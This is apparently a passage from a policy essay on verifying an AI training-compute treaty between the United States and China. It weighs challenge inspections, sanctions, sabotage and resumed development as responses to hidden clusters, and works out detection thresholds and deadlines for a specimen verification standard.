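A challenge inspection is the quickest way to get evidence on a suspected violation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one at short notice at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis. An AI agreement could count refusal as a breach in itself, so the other side would not have to prove what was inside. Requesting an inspection is a mild step and a mistaken one does little harm, so a government could justify it on weak evidence without waiting long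 for confirmation. However, inspectors need to know which site to visit.

Resuming one's own development is the most credible response, because companies and armies would be eager to do it. It could also be fast, since a gigawatt site running at a tenth of its best speed would match a hidden run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. But the honest side must have kept its large data centres, which its rival will see as a capacity for breakout, as Russia saw America's stored warheads. Resuming would not give the honest side whatever the cheater had learned from secret research. It also would not punish the cheater, which was Iklé's objection to responses that only restore the balance. If the agreement exists because both sides fear losing control of AI, resuming the race brings back the danger it was meant to prevent.

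Sanctions are slow by comparison. Daley suggests suspending access to each other's markets as one of several graduated penalties. That could badly hurt a trading country over a few years, but a hidden cluster that already has its chips would still finish its run. Sanctions might still deter a violation if the treaty made them automatic, so that a would-be cheat did not have to guess whether its trading partners would impose them.

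Sabotage could be fast enough. Some strategists argue that the great powers already deter each other from bids for dominance in AI by threatening cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An attacker would have to know where the site was, strike before the builders copied the model, and have strong evidence of a violation. If most alarms are false, as they were in the earlier example of 10,000 inspected sites, acting on the first one would usually mean attacking an innocent facility. But waiting for proof would lose the speed that makes sabotage attractive. Between nuclear powers, a threat to bomb a data centre on the other's territory is also hard to believe.

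*AI 2040* tries to make such a threat more believable. According to Hamamoto, its two powers build their new data centres within each other's reach, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each would move to seize the other's sites, and the owners would destroy their own machines to prevent their capture. This would destroy hardware instead of killing people, so a government might carry out the threat. But the threat is to declared data centres, so it would deter a cheat only if the cheat valued those more than whatever it expected to gain from the hidden one. The honest side would also lose many of the chips it would need to catch up.

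Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to go on accepting the agreement as technology and leaders change. That is true of every treaty in this history, yet START survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its signatories. The objection is stronger for an AI agreement because the balance between the parties could shift within months.

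### A specimen standard

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit every training run to 10²⁵ operations and to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the registration rule described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Suppose also that physical limits prevented a quick breakout at declared sites. A government that expected leads to erode could then call the agreement verifiable if it met this standard:

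*The other party has a 90 per cent chance of detecting any undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, at least three months before the cluster could complete 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors can shut the cluster down within those three months.*

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 260 days to complete a run that matters on this view. A cluster half that size needs about 17 months, and by then the legal developers' improving methods would have erased most of its two-year lead. Satellites also become unreliable at detecting clusters below roughly 10,000, so a lower figure would require a detection method that the open literature does not offer.

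The size of cluster a government must be able to find depends heavily on the treaty's limit and on beliefs about leads. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, which by the same arithmetic gives sizes from 1,000 to a million H100-equivalents. With the limit at 10²⁵, a government that expected leads to double would have to find clusters of about 1,300, which look from above like ordinary buildings with air conditioning. If the parties cut the limit by two-thirds a year to keep up with better algorithms, the size would fall from 10,000 to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two, and satellites that were good enough when the treaty began would soon be inadequate.

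A state that gives up its own largest training runs needs to be confident that others are complying when monitors find nothing. If the state starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating, a system that detects 90 per cent of violations would cut it to about 1 per cent, as in the earlier example, but one that detects 50 per cent would leave it at about 5. The weaker system might still deter cheating. If the state acts on only half of what it detects, a cheat loses on average once the loss from exposure is more than three times the gain, compared with 1.2 times for the stronger system. But the gain from a decisive model could be enormous, so it would be rash to rely on the loss being three times as large.

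No public evidence shows that monitors could reach 90 per cent against a well-hidden site of this size. Judging by the open literature alone, the United States would not meet its own standard today at the lower end of the range. Whether its intelligence agencies could close that gap is not public.

**Time.** Three months allows one for a challenge inspection, one for leaders to decide and one to shut the site down. The deadline for detection then depends on the size of the cluster:

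| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Latest time to detect it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 170 days after it starts |
| 20,000 | 40 days after it starts |
| 100,000 | 64 days before it starts |

Any cluster above about 29,000 would have to be detected before its owner switched it on. If the parties agreed on procedures and penalties in advance and cut the three months to one, that threshold would rise to about 87,000, even without better sensors.

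Inspectors would have the right to enter any suspected site and watch its owner power it down. If the owner refused, that would count as a violation and release the other side from the limit. Shutting down an unfinished training run meets Paul Nitze's test of denying the violator the benefit, without anyone building a more dangerous model.

A government concerned only about falling behind could plan to match the hidden run instead of shutting it down. It would then need weeks of warning instead of months and could accept weaker monitoring, but it would have to keep large data centres ready and would alarm its rival. A government that feared an uncontrollable system would still need to stop the run before training finished. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model uncontrollable, so the government would have no sound basis for waiting until the cluster had reached nine times the limit.
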